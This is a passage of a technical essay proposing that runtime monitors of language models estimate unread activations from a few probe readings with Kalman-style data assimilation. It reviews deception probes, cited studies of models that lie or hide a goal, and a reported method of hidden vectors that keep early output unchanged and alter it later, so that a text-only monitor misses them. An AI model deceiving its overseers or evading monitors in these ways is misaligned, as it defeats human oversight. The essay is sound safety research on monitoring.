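# Estimating a Model's Internal State from Partial Probes for Runtime Monitoring

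## What would the monitor estimate, and from what?

Runtime monitoring means checking an AI system while it works, early enough to stop it or call in a person. A monitor for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, can look at the text the model produces or at the numbers the model computes while producing it. These numbers can hold information that doesn't appear in the text, but a single conversation generates many millions of them, and reading and analysing them all takes computing power.

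Meteorologists have a similar shortage of measurements. Their instruments cover only some places, and the readings contain errors. They estimate the quantities they haven't measured using data assimilation, a family of methods that combine a forecasting model with sparse, noisy measurements.

The proposal is to monitor language models in the same way. A surrogate, which is an approximate model that takes less compute to run than the original, forecasts the language model's internal state one step ahead. Probes, which are small classifiers that each read one property, supply a few readings from the real model. The monitor moves the forecast part of the way towards these readings and starts the next forecast from the corrected estimate. At every step, it uses this best guess about the internal state, with a stated uncertainty, in place of a full reading.

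*Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the same cycle for dynamical systems in general, with a forecast that runs until observations arrive and an analysis step that then corrects it. *From Gradients to Riccati Geometry* (2026) is closely related work on language models. It treats the model's internal numbers as the hidden state of a noisy system, and each generated word as an observation that corrects the estimate of that state. The method is meant to adjust the model's computation as it writes, whereas a monitor would need only the estimate.

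### How a transformer produces text

Most large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens so far, a transformer computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A 500-token reply takes about 500 runs.

Within each round the model represents every token position by a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, which is small by current standards. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network (MLP) then processes each position separately. Both parts add their result to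 the vector and leave the old contents in the sum, which is why, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, researchers call the running vector the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the update from layer ℓ to the next as

r_{ℓ+1}(t) = r_ℓ(t) + Attn_ℓ(r_ℓ)_t + MLP_ℓ(r_ℓ(t)),

where r_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The equation is schematic, since real layers also rescale the vectors and differ in other details. After the last layer, a final linear step turns the vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. A position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions, so the last one is the only place where information from the whole text can come together.

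Activations, or hidden states, are all the numbers the model computes between its input and its output. A residual vector of 4,096 numbers after each of 32 layers makes 131,072 numbers per token, or about 131 million for a thousand-token exchange, not counting those inside the attention and feed-forward parts. A probe at one layer and one position reads one of these vectors.

Control engineers would want to know which of these quantities make up the state, meaning the set that, together with future inputs, determines how the system evolves. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) gives two answers. In one section, the state is the activations across layers, with tokens as the inputs and token probabilities as the output. In another, the state is the sequence of tokens so far. Both descriptions are legitimate, because a model with fixed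 weights turns the same tokens into the same activations, apart from rounding. Anyone who has the weights and the transcript can therefore recover activations that weren't read at the time by running the model again.

### How a probe works

Researchers began to use probes widely between about 2016 and 2019, to find out whether a layer's activations contained such things as syntactic categories or the length of a sentence, according to the history in Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The simplest kind, the linear probe, is a logistic regression. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives its formula for deception as

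P(deceptive | h) = σ(w·h + b).

Here h is the activation vector at the chosen layer and position, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes about 0.88, and −2 becomes about 0.12.

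To train the probe, an engineer collects texts with known labels, such as honest and deceptive replies, runs the model on them and saves h each time. An optimiser then adjusts w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, until the formula gives values near 1 for the deceptive replies and near 0 for the honest ones. The engineer tests the probe on texts not used in training and, if it is still accurate, attaches it to the running model, where it requires one multiplication per entry of h.

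### How to score a monitor

A monitor can fail by ranking cases in the wrong order or, separately, by assigning them the wrong probabilities. Suppose two monitors each judge the same five replies, two of which are harmful.

| Reply | Harmful? | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | no | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | yes | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 4 | no | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | no | 0.10 | 0.70 |

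AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the ordering as the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Pairing each of the two harmful replies with each of the three harmless ones gives six pairs. Both monitors order five of them correctly, missing only reply 3 against reply 2, so both have an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A monitor that scores far below 0.5 ranks cases backwards, so its scores still carry information about them.

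The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with harmful coded as 1 and harmless as 0. Lower is better. Monitor A scores (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01)/5 = 0.16. Monitor B scores 0.39, which is worse than the 0.24 it would get by always giving a probability of 0.4.

Monitor B's problem is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated monitor gives replies a probability of 0.8, about 80% of them are harmful. In this set, 40% of the replies are harmful, but monitor B's average probability is 0.84, compared with 0.42 for monitor A. Five cases are far too few to judge calibration reliably. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, monitor A flags two replies and monitor B flags all five.

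Much of the probing literature reports only AUROC, which is a gap for data assimilation because the method weights each reading by its stated uncertainty. AUROC measures ranking, and a probe can rank prompts well even when its thresholds are useless. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models and found similar AUROC on two successors of each. But a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

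### Three things called "internal state"

Most literally, the monitor would estimate **unread activations**, the values at layers or token positions it skipped. These always have a true value, so an engineer can record every activation in a test run, hide most of them from the monitor, and measure the estimate's error. It is less clear what that error means for safety, because a deception probe responds to one direction among thousands. If activations vary little along that direction, an estimate can be close overall and still get the probe's answer wrong.

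**A meaningful variable.** A safety team would usually prefer to know something people can put into words, such as what the model takes to be true or whether it intends to deceive. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) report a success in a small world in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. They gave a 40-layer model short passages stating the country, occupation and favourite food of two named people, and tried to recover these six facts from the activations.

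Detecting the words "Alice", "Bob", "Laos" and "Peru" doesn't show who lives where, so Feng and colleagues use a two-stage method. First, linear probes at layer 20 label each token's activation with a value such as "Laos", or with nothing. A similarity measure then matches each country, occupation and food to a name, using a component that the activations of connected words share. To isolate that component, the researchers erased the information about which words belonged together, shifted the activations in different directions and measured which shifts restored the model's correct answers. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture the component.

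The researchers trained the probes on template sentences. The probes recovered all six facts in 97% of passages written that way, 55% of passages that retold the same facts as short stories, and 26% of Spanish translations. Asking the model directly did better, at 100%, 93% and 40% respectively. But when the researchers put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the passage, exact answers from questioning fell to 7% on the template sentences, while the probes stayed at 98%.

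This result is encouraging for a monitor, because the activations remained faithful to the passage when the replies did not. But the test world was tiny, with 14 to 60 possible values in each category, and when a passage had three people, the similarity measure no longer clearly separated the second from the third. Feng and colleagues also took their true values from the facts they had used to generate the passages. Those facts describe the text, so they are a proxy for what the model represents only if it understood what it read.

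There is no such list of facts for intent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they would need, which are ones they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Even belief, a more modest notion, is open to dispute. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* holds that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

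Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid part of the problem by looking only for statements that the model believes to be false. They count the model as believing something if the context contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it once the researchers remove an incentive to say otherwise, or if the model did well in training that required learning it. The resulting labels don't cover deceptive intent or statements that are true but misleading.

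A probe can fit its training labels without measuring the property they name. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used a game in which a model should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a "truth" probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. Jayabahu tested such probes on conversations with rivals, using a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to always lie in them, and their AUROC for the true bit averaged 0.006. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the bit was still recoverable, though perhaps only as a copy of the prompt, which states it. Decoding a fact from activations also does not show that the model believes it or uses it.

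**Future behaviour.** The third target is what the model will do next, such as give a wrong answer or a harmful reply. This is the easiest of the meaningful targets to score, because someone can later check what the model did. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained linear probes to predict from the question alone whether the model's answer would be correct. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes probes that score a reply as the model writes it, so they must predict whether the whole exchange will be harmful before it is complete.

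Performance varies a good deal. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which also predicts success before the model starts to answer, linear probes were less accurate on models that reason at length. For GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network reached 0.76. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried to predict, just before a model began to reason, whether it would later produce a particular marker in its output. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks, and on two of them its result could not be statistically distinguished from guessing.

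Because token sampling is partly random, the same internal state can lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A monitor's forecast can therefore be, at best, a well-calibrated probability. Stopping a reply also prevents anyone from seeing how it would have turned out, so a fair test needs runs in which the monitor makes forecasts but doesn't intervene.

### Who is watching

How much a monitor has to estimate depends on who runs it. The operator, usually the company that serves the model, can read every activation. An outsider, such as a customer or an external auditor, may have only the text, or the text with token probabilities. Auditors call these white-box and black-box access. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) defines white-box access as full access to weights, activations and gradients, and black-box access as submitting inputs and observing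 outputs. The operator can save money by estimating the activations instead of reading them all, and can always check the estimate against a full reading. An outsider could learn about the activations only by estimating them, unless the weights are public, in which case the outsider can rerun the transcript through the model to read them.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested levels of access between these positions. They trained lie detectors for four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters and widened the access in steps, from the reply text to the word probabilities and then to the hidden layers, one at a time, starting from the output end. Adding the first of these layers helped most. Deeper access added little, and it did not always help on kinds of lie that were absent from the training data. This supports data assimilation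 in one respect, since a small reading can evidently carry most of the usable signal, at least about lies. But if one layer is nearly enough, estimating the others gains little for that purpose, and the forecast would have to be useful in some other way, for instance by letting the monitor skip tokens.

An outsider faces a harder limit. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one of them is lying. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts have the same structure. A probe that read activations across several layers and tokens told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.995. An outsider who estimated the internal state from the text of the denial alone would reach the same estimate for both models. To do better, the outsider would need token probabilities that happen to differ between the models, or a surrogate fitted to the specific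 model under suspicion.

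## How does data assimilation work?

Data assimilation starts from two equations, one for how the hidden state changes and one for how the sensors respond to it. In the simplest version both are linear:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + η(t)

y(t) = H x(t) + ε(t)

The state x(t) is a column of numbers, and the matrix A converts the state at step t into the state at step t+1. The readings y(t) are a second, usually much shorter, column. The observation operator H maps the state to what perfect sensors would read. If the state consists of a position and a velocity and the only sensor measures position, H is the row (1 0), which keeps the first number and drops the second. If the state is an activation vector and the only sensor is a linear probe, H is the row of the probe's weights.

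The last term in each equation is a random error that averages zero. Process noise, η(t), represents everything A leaves out, and observation noise, ε(t), represents sensor errors. The covariance matrices Q and R describe how large these errors tend to be. The diagonal of a covariance matrix contains the variance, or average square, of each error, and the other entries are covariances, which are the average products of two errors. A covariance is positive when the two errors tend to have the same sign and zero when they are unrelated. Engineers can also add a term for known inputs, which for a language model would be the incoming tokens.

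Few real systems are linear, but the tutorial *Kalman Linear Attention 1* explains that an engineer can treat mild departures from linearity as extra noise. Q and R therefore also control how much weight the dynamics and the sensors each get.

### The Kalman filter

The standard way to estimate x(t) from the readings so far comes from Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*. The Kalman filter stores an estimate of the state and a covariance matrix P for the errors of that estimate, and it revises both at every step. First comes the forecast:

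x_f = A x_a

P_f = A P_a Aᵀ + Q

The subscript a marks the corrected estimate from the previous step, which meteorologists call the analysis, and f marks the forecast. The raised T means that the matrix has its rows and columns swapped. The term A P_a Aᵀ carries the old uncertainty through the dynamics, and Q adds the new uncertainty that has arisen since. When a reading arrives, the update follows:

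d = y − H x_f

K = P_f Hᵀ (H P_f Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x_a = x_f + K d

P_a = (I − K H) P_f

The innovation d is the difference between the actual reading and the predicted one. The gain matrix K sets how far each state variable moves per unit of innovation. K is the ratio of P_f Hᵀ, the covariance between the error in each state variable and the error in the predicted reading, to the total variance of the innovation. That variance is the sum of the forecast's contribution, H P_f Hᵀ, and the sensor's, R. I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged.

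### A worked example

An object moves along a line, and a sensor measures its position but not its velocity. Suppose the last estimate was position 1 and velocity 1, each with a variance of 1 and with no covariance between them. In one time step the object covers a distance equal to its velocity, so

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

and the forecast is (2, 1). With no process noise, the forecast covariance is

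P_f = [[2, 1], [1, 1]].

The variance of the position has grown from 1 to 2 because the error in the velocity has added to the error in the position. For the same reason, the two errors are now correlated, with a covariance of 1. If the object is faster than estimated, it is probably also further along than estimated.

Now the sensor reads 3, with a noise variance R of 2. The innovation is 3 − 2 = 1 and its variance is 2 + 2 = 4. The gain is (2, 1)/4 = (0.5, 0.25), so the new estimate is

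(2, 1) + 1 × (0.5, 0.25) = (2.5, 1.25),

with covariance [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 0.75]]. The position moves halfway towards the reading because the forecast and the sensor are equally uncertain. The velocity rises to 1.25 and its variance falls from 1 to 0.75, although nothing measured it. A second reading one step later would bring that variance down to 0.42. With no readings at all, the variance of the position would go from 2 to 5 and then to 10.

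The position reading improves the estimate of the unmeasured velocity only because the forecast errors in position and velocity covary. If the forecast covariance had been [[2, 0], [0, 1]], the gain would have been (0.5, 0), and the reading would have carried no information about velocity. In this example, the errors could stay uncorrelated for only one step, since the next forecast would relate them again. If A never mixed the two variables, no number of position readings would improve the velocity estimate. Engineers can check for this in advance with a rank test on A and H.

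A covariance with the wrong sign is worse than none. If an engineer's model gave a covariance of −1 when the true value is 1, the filter would lower the velocity estimate to 0.75 when it should have raised it, and the computed variance would still fall to 0.75. The formulas for P don't use the readings, so the computed uncertainty shrinks whether or not the model is right. To detect the mistake, the engineer has to check separately whether the size of the innovations matches what the filter's variance implies.

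When A, H, Q and R are correct, no linear method has a lower mean squared error than the filter, whatever the shape of the noise. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), no method of any kind does better. *Kalman Linear Attention 1* points out that the filter needs to keep only its latest estimate and covariance, which let it run on the Apollo spacecraft's computers with kilobytes of memory. A monitor built this way would do the same amount of computation for each token, however many came before it.

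*Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes filtering, which estimates the present state from past and present readings, from smoothing, which also uses later ones. Smoothing is more accurate for every moment except the last. A runtime monitor can only use filtering, but someone investigating an incident afterwards could use smoothing.

### Ensembles for large systems

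The equations above become impractical when the state is large. A weather service's state has about a billion variables, so its covariance matrix would have 10^18 entries. The matrix is symmetric, so only half of them need to be stored, but at eight bytes each they would still fill four exabytes. That is more than twice the size of the 1.4-exabyte archive at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (*Annual Report 2025*, 2026). A language model's state is smaller, but a 32-layer model with 131,072 residual-stream values per token would need a matrix of about 17 billion entries, and the filter would have to recompute it at every token.

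The ensemble Kalman filter avoids the matrix by running the forecasting model many times from slightly different starting states and using the spread of the runs in place of P_f. It also handles nonlinear forecasts, because each run can use the full nonlinear model instead of A.

Five runs ending at (4, 2), (0, 0), (2, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 1) are enough to reproduce the worked example. Their mean is (2, 1), and their sample covariance, which divides the summed products of deviations by 4, is [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. The gain is therefore (0.5, 0.25) as before, and the filter applies it to each run separately. The run at (0, 0) has an innovation of 3, so it moves to (1.5, 0.75).

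However, if every run used the same reading of 3, the corrected runs would have a position variance of 0.5 instead of the correct 1. The usual remedy is to add different random noise, with variance R, to the reading for each run, which restores the missing spread on average. *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* also uses this method.

Small ensembles cause further trouble. The sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so in an ensemble of 80, two unrelated variables will typically show a correlation of about 0.1 by chance. With millions of readings, each one would then nudge many variables it has nothing to do with. Two standard repairs are:

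- **Localisation** multiplies each sample covariance by a factor that falls from 1 for neighbouring variables to 0 for distant ones. A pressure reading in Paris then can't alter the estimate for Tokyo. The engineer has to know beforehand which variables are too far apart to matter to each other.
- **Inflation** pushes the runs slightly away from their mean after each update, because ensembles tend to become too narrow and the filter then gives new readings too little weight. Pushing them 5% further out raises every variance by about 10%.

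*Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* tested an ensemble filter on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos in space and time. The filter estimated the full state from partial, noisy sensor readings accurately enough for a controller to suppress the chaos in real time. This worked with both a simplified physical model and a surrogate learned from data. The result with the learned surrogate is more relevant to language models, because any surrogate for them would have to be learned.

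### Variational methods

Variational methods reach the same estimate by minimisation. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) gives the function to minimise, in its basic form, as

J(δx) = ½ δxᵀ B⁻¹ δx + ½ (H δx − d)ᵀ R⁻¹ (H δx − d),

where δx is the correction to the forecast, B is the covariance of the forecast's errors (the role P_f played above) and d is again the innovation. The first term is a penalty for moving away from the forecast and the second is a penalty for missing the readings.

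With the numbers from the worked example, and writing p and v for the corrections to position and velocity, this becomes

J = ½(p² − 2pv + 2v²) + ¼(p − 1)².

The function being minimised equals 0.25 both when the forecast is left unchanged and when the estimate matches the reading exactly, with p = 1 and the best accompanying v of 0.5. Its minimum, 0.125, is at p = 0.5 and v = 0.25, which is the Kalman filter's correction. Minimisation and the Kalman filter always agree in the linear case, but a minimiser can search for the lowest point without writing out the huge matrices.

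ECMWF has used a version of data assimilation called 4D-Var since 1997. Its predecessor, 3D-Var, treated all the readings in a time window as simultaneous. 4D-Var searches for the starting state whose forecast over the whole window, now 12 hours, best fits each reading at the time an instrument took it. Searching with the full weather model would take too much computation, so ECMWF uses a linearised version at lower resolution. It then reruns the full model from the improved starting state, linearises again and repeats, four times in all. The search therefore runs on a surrogate, which the full model corrects at every round. A monitor designed to avoid full readings would not have that correction.

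ECMWF at first derived the covariance matrix B from long-run statistics, so it was the same whatever the weather. According to *Fifty years of data assimilation at ECMWF* (2025), this often misrepresented the errors when conditions were changing fast, for instance while a tropical cyclone was developing. Since 2011, an ensemble of parallel assimilations has supplied error estimates for the day's weather. A monitor that used one fixed covariance matrix for all conversations would probably have the old system's weakness and be least reliable when a conversation took an unusual turn.

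### Particle filters

The Kalman filter and its relatives summarise uncertainty as a best estimate with a spread around it. This works poorly when the state could be one of two very different things. For example, if a model is either following its instructions or pursuing some other goal, the best estimate may be an average of the two that matches no state the model is ever in.

A particle filter can represent such a split. It keeps many complete guesses at the state, called particles, and runs each one forward through the model. When a reading arrives, the filter weights each particle by how probable that reading would be if the particle were the true state. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, which duplicates good guesses and removes bad ones. This procedure doesn't require linear dynamics or Gaussian noise.

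But particle filters fail when particles must fit many independent readings. Suppose a random particle has a one in two chance of fitting any single reading acceptably. Then about one particle in a thousand fits ten independent readings, and about one in 10^30 fits a hundred. One particle ends up with almost all the weight, so the filter is left with a single guess, probably a bad one, and no longer represents the uncertainty. A particle filter could suit a monitor that tracks a handful of summary variables, but it could not track thousands of activations unless strong structure reduced them to a few variables.

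### Learned methods

Much recent work replaces parts of these methods with neural networks. *The convergence of machine learning and data assimilation in Earth system science* (Arcucci, Healy and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 35 experts. Some learned components are already used operationally, such as an observation operator for microwave measurements over sea ice. Researchers also use networks to approximate the derivatives that 4D-Var needs, or to choose the localisation and inflation settings.

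Some systems go further and learn the whole path from observations to an estimate or a forecast. Aardvark and AI-Var do this using past analyses as the correct answers. *GraphDOP* (2024) learns to forecast directly from observations, without such analyses. Arcucci and colleagues judged that end-to-end systems were still largely at the research stage. They also describe latent-space assimilation, in which a network compresses the state into far fewer variables and the filter works on those. This is the version closest to what a language-model monitor would need, because filtering every activation would be impractical.

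In *Data Assimilation in a Time of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk critical of learned methods, Penny (2025) argued that learned forecasting models respond wrongly to small changes in the starting state. This weakness matters a great deal because an ensemble filter computes its covariances from those responses. Penny, who heads weather forecasting at Sofar Ocean, cited an experiment by Slivinski and colleagues (2025) that put several learned weather models into an 80-member ensemble Kalman filter. All of them did worse than a physical model with a fairly coarse grid. Only a hybrid of physics and machine learning lasted beyond 30 days of repeated forecasts and updates.

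Yet learned models forecast very well. ECMWF's learned system beats its physical one on most measures, typically with 5–15% less error in the medium range, and it starts from the state that 4D-Var estimates. So a surrogate for a language model could predict the next activations accurately and still be a bad basis for estimating the unread ones. Its developers would need to perturb the real model's activations slightly and check that the surrogate's forecasts change in the same way as the real model's later activations.

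How developers sample the training data can also affect forecasting skill. Penny reports an experiment on the Lorenz-63 equations, a three-variable chaotic system, in which training on only every sixteenth time step markedly reduced a learned model's forecasting skill. A surrogate trained on activations from only some time steps might also lose skill.

### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is the main success of data assimilation. *From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, reports that ECMWF receives about 800 million observations a day, of which about 60 million pass quality control and are available to its forecasting system. Most come from around 90 satellite instruments. The system has to estimate the state of the atmosphere across the globe at a spacing of about 9 km and at 137 heights. If that state has a billion variables, each 12-hour window has roughly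 one available observation for every 30 variables, and many observations overlap.

The forecasting model fills gaps in the observations by carrying in information from better-observed places and earlier times. Carrassi and colleagues give the oceans and the Southern Hemisphere as the classic examples, because routine measurements there were scarce. Without regular corrections from observations, the model would drift. Modigliani and colleagues say that its forecasts would eventually be little better than the average climate of each location.

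The usefulness of a forecast can depend on the quality of the estimate. Hurricane Otis made landfall as a Category 5 storm, the highest category, after most models had predicted that it would peak at tropical storm strength. Zaplotnik, Schroettle and colleagues (2025), in *Towards higher resolution data assimilation in ECMWF IFS*, reran the case with 4D-Var at a higher resolution and reproduced the storm's rapid strengthening. That was one storm, and they already knew the outcome, but weather services can routinely compare their forecasts with what happened. They can also leave out one type of observation, run the system again and measure how much worse the forecasts get.

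Assimilating raw sensor measurements can work better than assimilating quantities inferred from them, a lesson from meteorology that also applies to probes. Satellites measure radiation, from which scientists must infer temperature and humidity. Weather services used to make this conversion first, then assimilate the resulting temperature profiles. At most centres this had at best a neutral effect on forecasts, according to ECMWF's history. Scientists had to fill in missing detail from typical past conditions, so the profiles contained errors that were hard to describe statistically. ECMWF did better when it assimilated the radiation measurements themselves, using an observation operator to predict what the satellite should measure.

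A probe's output probability is a converted measurement of this kind, because it depends on how common the property was in the probe's training data. By analogy, a monitor might do better to assimilate the probe's raw score and model how that score depends on the state.

### A neuron's ion channels

Neuroscience offers a smaller precedent that in some ways is closer to the language-model problem. Ion channels are pores in a neuron's membrane that let particular charged atoms through. Moye and Diekman (2018), in *Data Assimilation Methods for Neuronal State and Parameter Estimation*, give the basic equation

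C dV/dt = I_app − Σ I_ion,

in which V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, I_app is the current an experimenter injects and the sum runs over the currents through the different kinds of channel. An electrode can record the voltage of a living cell, but it records only the combined effect of all the channels.

Morris, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Single shot detection of alterations across multiple ionic currents*, tried to recover the separate currents from the voltage alone. They injected a chaotic current into neurons in slices of rat brain and fitted a model with 67 unknown parameters to 800-millisecond stretches of the recording. They then added a drug known to block one kind of channel, repeated the procedure and compared the estimated currents. For each drug, they fitted 15 to 19 overlapping stretches before and after adding it.

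| Drug | Channel it blocks | Block expected from earlier studies | Estimated block (median, mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iberiotoxin | BK | 0–86%, depending on the channel's subunits | 12%, 15% |
| Apamin | SK | about 100% for the commonest subtype | 100%, 74% |
| 4-aminopyridine | A-type | 13–25% | 24%, 19% |
| ZD7288 | HCN | 70–85% | 100%, 86% |

For all four drugs, the method detected a significant fall in the current through the channel the drug targets. The sizes agree reasonably well with earlier studies for three of the drugs, but the expected range for iberiotoxin is too wide to test the estimate well. With every drug except apamin, the method also found changes in currents that the drug does not target. After iberiotoxin, the estimated leak current rose by 46% on average, a larger relative change than in the BK current. Morris and colleagues think these were real side effects, which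 is plausible but can't be determined from the recordings.

Morris and colleagues recovered all 67 parameters to within 0.2% on artificial data from their own model. Real neurons were harder because nobody knows their exact equations, and different starting guesses led to different parameters. The estimated currents were more stable, and in simulations with added noise they were about a third as uncertain as the parameters that determine them, because errors in related parameters partly cancelled. A monitor could likewise estimate a property such as a probe's score more precisely than the individual activations if that property depended on a well-determined combination of them.

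Morris and colleagues worked on finished recordings, but Ullah and Schiff (2010), in *Assimilating Seizure Dynamics*, had already followed a neuron step by step, as a monitor would have to. They used an unscented Kalman filter, which passes a small, carefully chosen set of states through the nonlinear equations. It tracked the gating variables, which describe how far each kind of channel is open, from the voltage alone. They then deliberately replaced a voltage-dependent rate in the model's sodium channel with a constant, so that the model could no longer produce electrical spikes by itself. When the filter could adjust that constant as it ran, it still followed the cell and estimated the missing rate to within about 25%.

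The filter could tolerate only limited error in the model. When Ullah and Schiff held the concentrations of sodium and potassium ions fixed, the filter could not track a seizure, during which those concentrations change a great deal. No amount of voltage data could make up for this, because the model no longer had these slow variables for the filter to adjust. A surrogate for a language model could fail in the same way if it left out something that stays constant in ordinary conversations but changes in dangerous ones.

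Such estimates are difficult to check. Wells, Morris and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimation of ionic currents and compensation mechanisms from recursive piecewise assimilation* that no instrument can record the gating variables or the separate currents over time, so they relied on drugs with known effects. Ullah and Schiff made one direct comparison, using simultaneous recordings from two connected cells. They estimated each cell's voltage from the other's and reported that both estimates followed the real recordings. Checking is easier for language models, because engineers can record every activation in a test run.

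They can also choose the inputs, and this choice mattered a great deal in the neuron experiments. Wells and colleagues explain that a steady current would not have made the cell's behaviour varied enough to determine all 67 parameters. The injected current had to push the voltage above and below its resting level, and vary both quickly and slowly, for the recording to contain enough information to tell the channels apart.

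## Can partial readings determine the internal state?

In the worked example, readings of position improved the estimate of velocity. Whether sensors can do this depends on both what they measure and how the system evolves. Control engineers distinguish two properties. A system is **observable** if its outputs over time, together with any known inputs, determine its starting state. It is **reconstructible** if they determine its current state. If there is no noise and the dynamics are known, an observable system is also reconstructible, because the current state can be computed from the starting state. A reconstructible system may not be observable, because different starting states can produce the same outputs and lead to the same current state. A runtime monitor needs only the current state, so reconstructibility is enough.

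### The rank test

Linear systems with constant matrices have a standard test for observability, which Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, describe as background to their own study of language models. The engineer stacks the matrices

H, HA, HA², …, HA^(n−1)

on top of one another, where n is the number of state variables. The system is observable exactly when the stack has rank n, which means that n of its rows are independent. Without noise, the first reading equals H times the starting state, the next equals HA times the starting state, and so on. Each row is therefore one equation in n unknowns, and n independent equations have a single solution.

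With a position sensor, H is (1 0) and HA is (1 1), so the stack is

[[1, 0], [1, 1]],

which has rank 2. The first reading gives the position, the next gives position plus velocity, and subtracting one from the other gives the velocity. With a velocity sensor, H is (0 1) and HA is (0 1) again, so the rank is only 1. Every reading repeats the velocity. An observer could work out how far the object had moved since the start, but not where it was, however many readings came in.

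The test ignores noise, so a system can pass it even when noisy readings give a very inaccurate estimate of its state. Suppose the time steps are so short that the object's position changes by only 0.01 times its velocity in each step. HA becomes (1 0.01), and the rank is still 2. But to get the velocity, the observer must multiply the difference between two position readings by 100, which also multiplies the error in that difference by 100. If each reading is typically off by 1, the velocity is typically off by about 141.

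Engineers measure this with the observability Gramian, a matrix that adds up how strongly the starting state affects the outputs over time. Mabrok and Zafari explain that its small eigenvalues correspond to the parts of the state that are hard to observe. For two readings in this example, the eigenvalues are about 2 and 0.00005, and the smaller one corresponds almost entirely to the velocity.

A transformer has no constant A and H. Engineers have extended the rank test to smooth nonlinear systems, but Liu, Soatto and colleagues point out in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) that the extended test's smoothness assumptions don't hold for language models. They reason directly about the text instead.

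### What the text reveals

Liu and colleagues define a language model's state as a sliding window of C tokens, where C is the context length. At each step, the oldest token drops out and the newly generated one comes in. In their analysis, the activations are a function of this window.

Their first theorem assumes that each new token is a deterministic function of the window. After t steps, an observer of the output can reconstruct the last t tokens of the window, and once t reaches the window length C, the observer can reconstruct all of it. For example, if a four-token window starts out filled with a prompt the observer can't see, after one step it contains three prompt tokens and one output token. After four steps it contains only output tokens, all of which the observer has seen. The observer can then reconstruct the current state, even though the prompt may be impossible to recover.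 The argument also holds under random sampling, as long as the observer sees which tokens the software picked.

The theorem has limited practical use. Many current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so most conversations end long before the output has replaced the prompt in the context window. In practice, an observer must therefore know the prompt to know what the window contains. Computing the activations from those contents also requires the model's weights.

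An outsider often doesn't know the whole prompt, because commercial chatbots usually start from a system prompt, which contains developer instructions that the user can't see. Liu and colleagues model the system prompt as a part of the context window that the output never overwrites. They tried 100 different one-token system prompts on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, always took the most probable next token, and compared outputs up to 100 tokens long. The largest group of system prompts that led to identical text made up about 35% of the total for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B, although the activations differed within each group.

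These percentages don't carry over to real products, because a single hidden token has little influence and always taking the most probable token conceals small shifts in the probabilities. When the researchers optimised the user's prompt to tell system prompts apart, the largest ambiguous group for GPT-2 shrank to about 1%. The group still had more than one member, though, and a developer who wants to hide something can also optimise. Liu and colleagues searched for hidden vectors that would leave the text unchanged at first and alter it later. With one such vector, GPT-2 answered "how are you?" by introducing itself as a student, as it did without the vector, and then asked for money. Finding such vectors took under ten minutes on old graphics cards. An outside monitor that estimated the state from the first few words could not have detected the vector.

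### From activations back to text

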